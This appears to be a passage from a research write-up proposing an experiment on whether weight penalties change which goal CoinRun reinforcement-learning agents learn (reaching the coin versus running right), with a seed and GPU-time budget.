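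Ordinary performance tests can't show which goal an agent has learned. If a penalty helped CoinRun agents in new levels with the coin at the end, they might have become better at finding the coin or better at running to the right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that methods that usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when an agent has learned the wrong goal. A more capable agent could pursue that goal more successfully.

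A useful experiment would need the same safeguards as a weight decay sweep on images. If a small share of the training levels had misplaced coins, agents might learn to respond to both the coin and its usual position. For each strength of the penalty, the experimenter would count how often agents reached the coin, ran past it to the end, or did neither.

Random seeds can change an agent's preference, so each setting would need many runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per agent, so 100 seeds at each of seven penalty strengths would take about 470 hours, or less than three weeks on one GPU.

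Varying the share of training levels with a misplaced coin would separate some of the explanations. If a weight penalty acts like a penalty on description length, agents trained with a stronger one should need more of these levels before they pursue the coin. If it mainly discourages memorization, they should need fewer, especially when training uses a small, fixed set of levels. If no training level distinguishes the two goals, a stronger penalty may make agents slower or less decisive without changing which goal they pursue.
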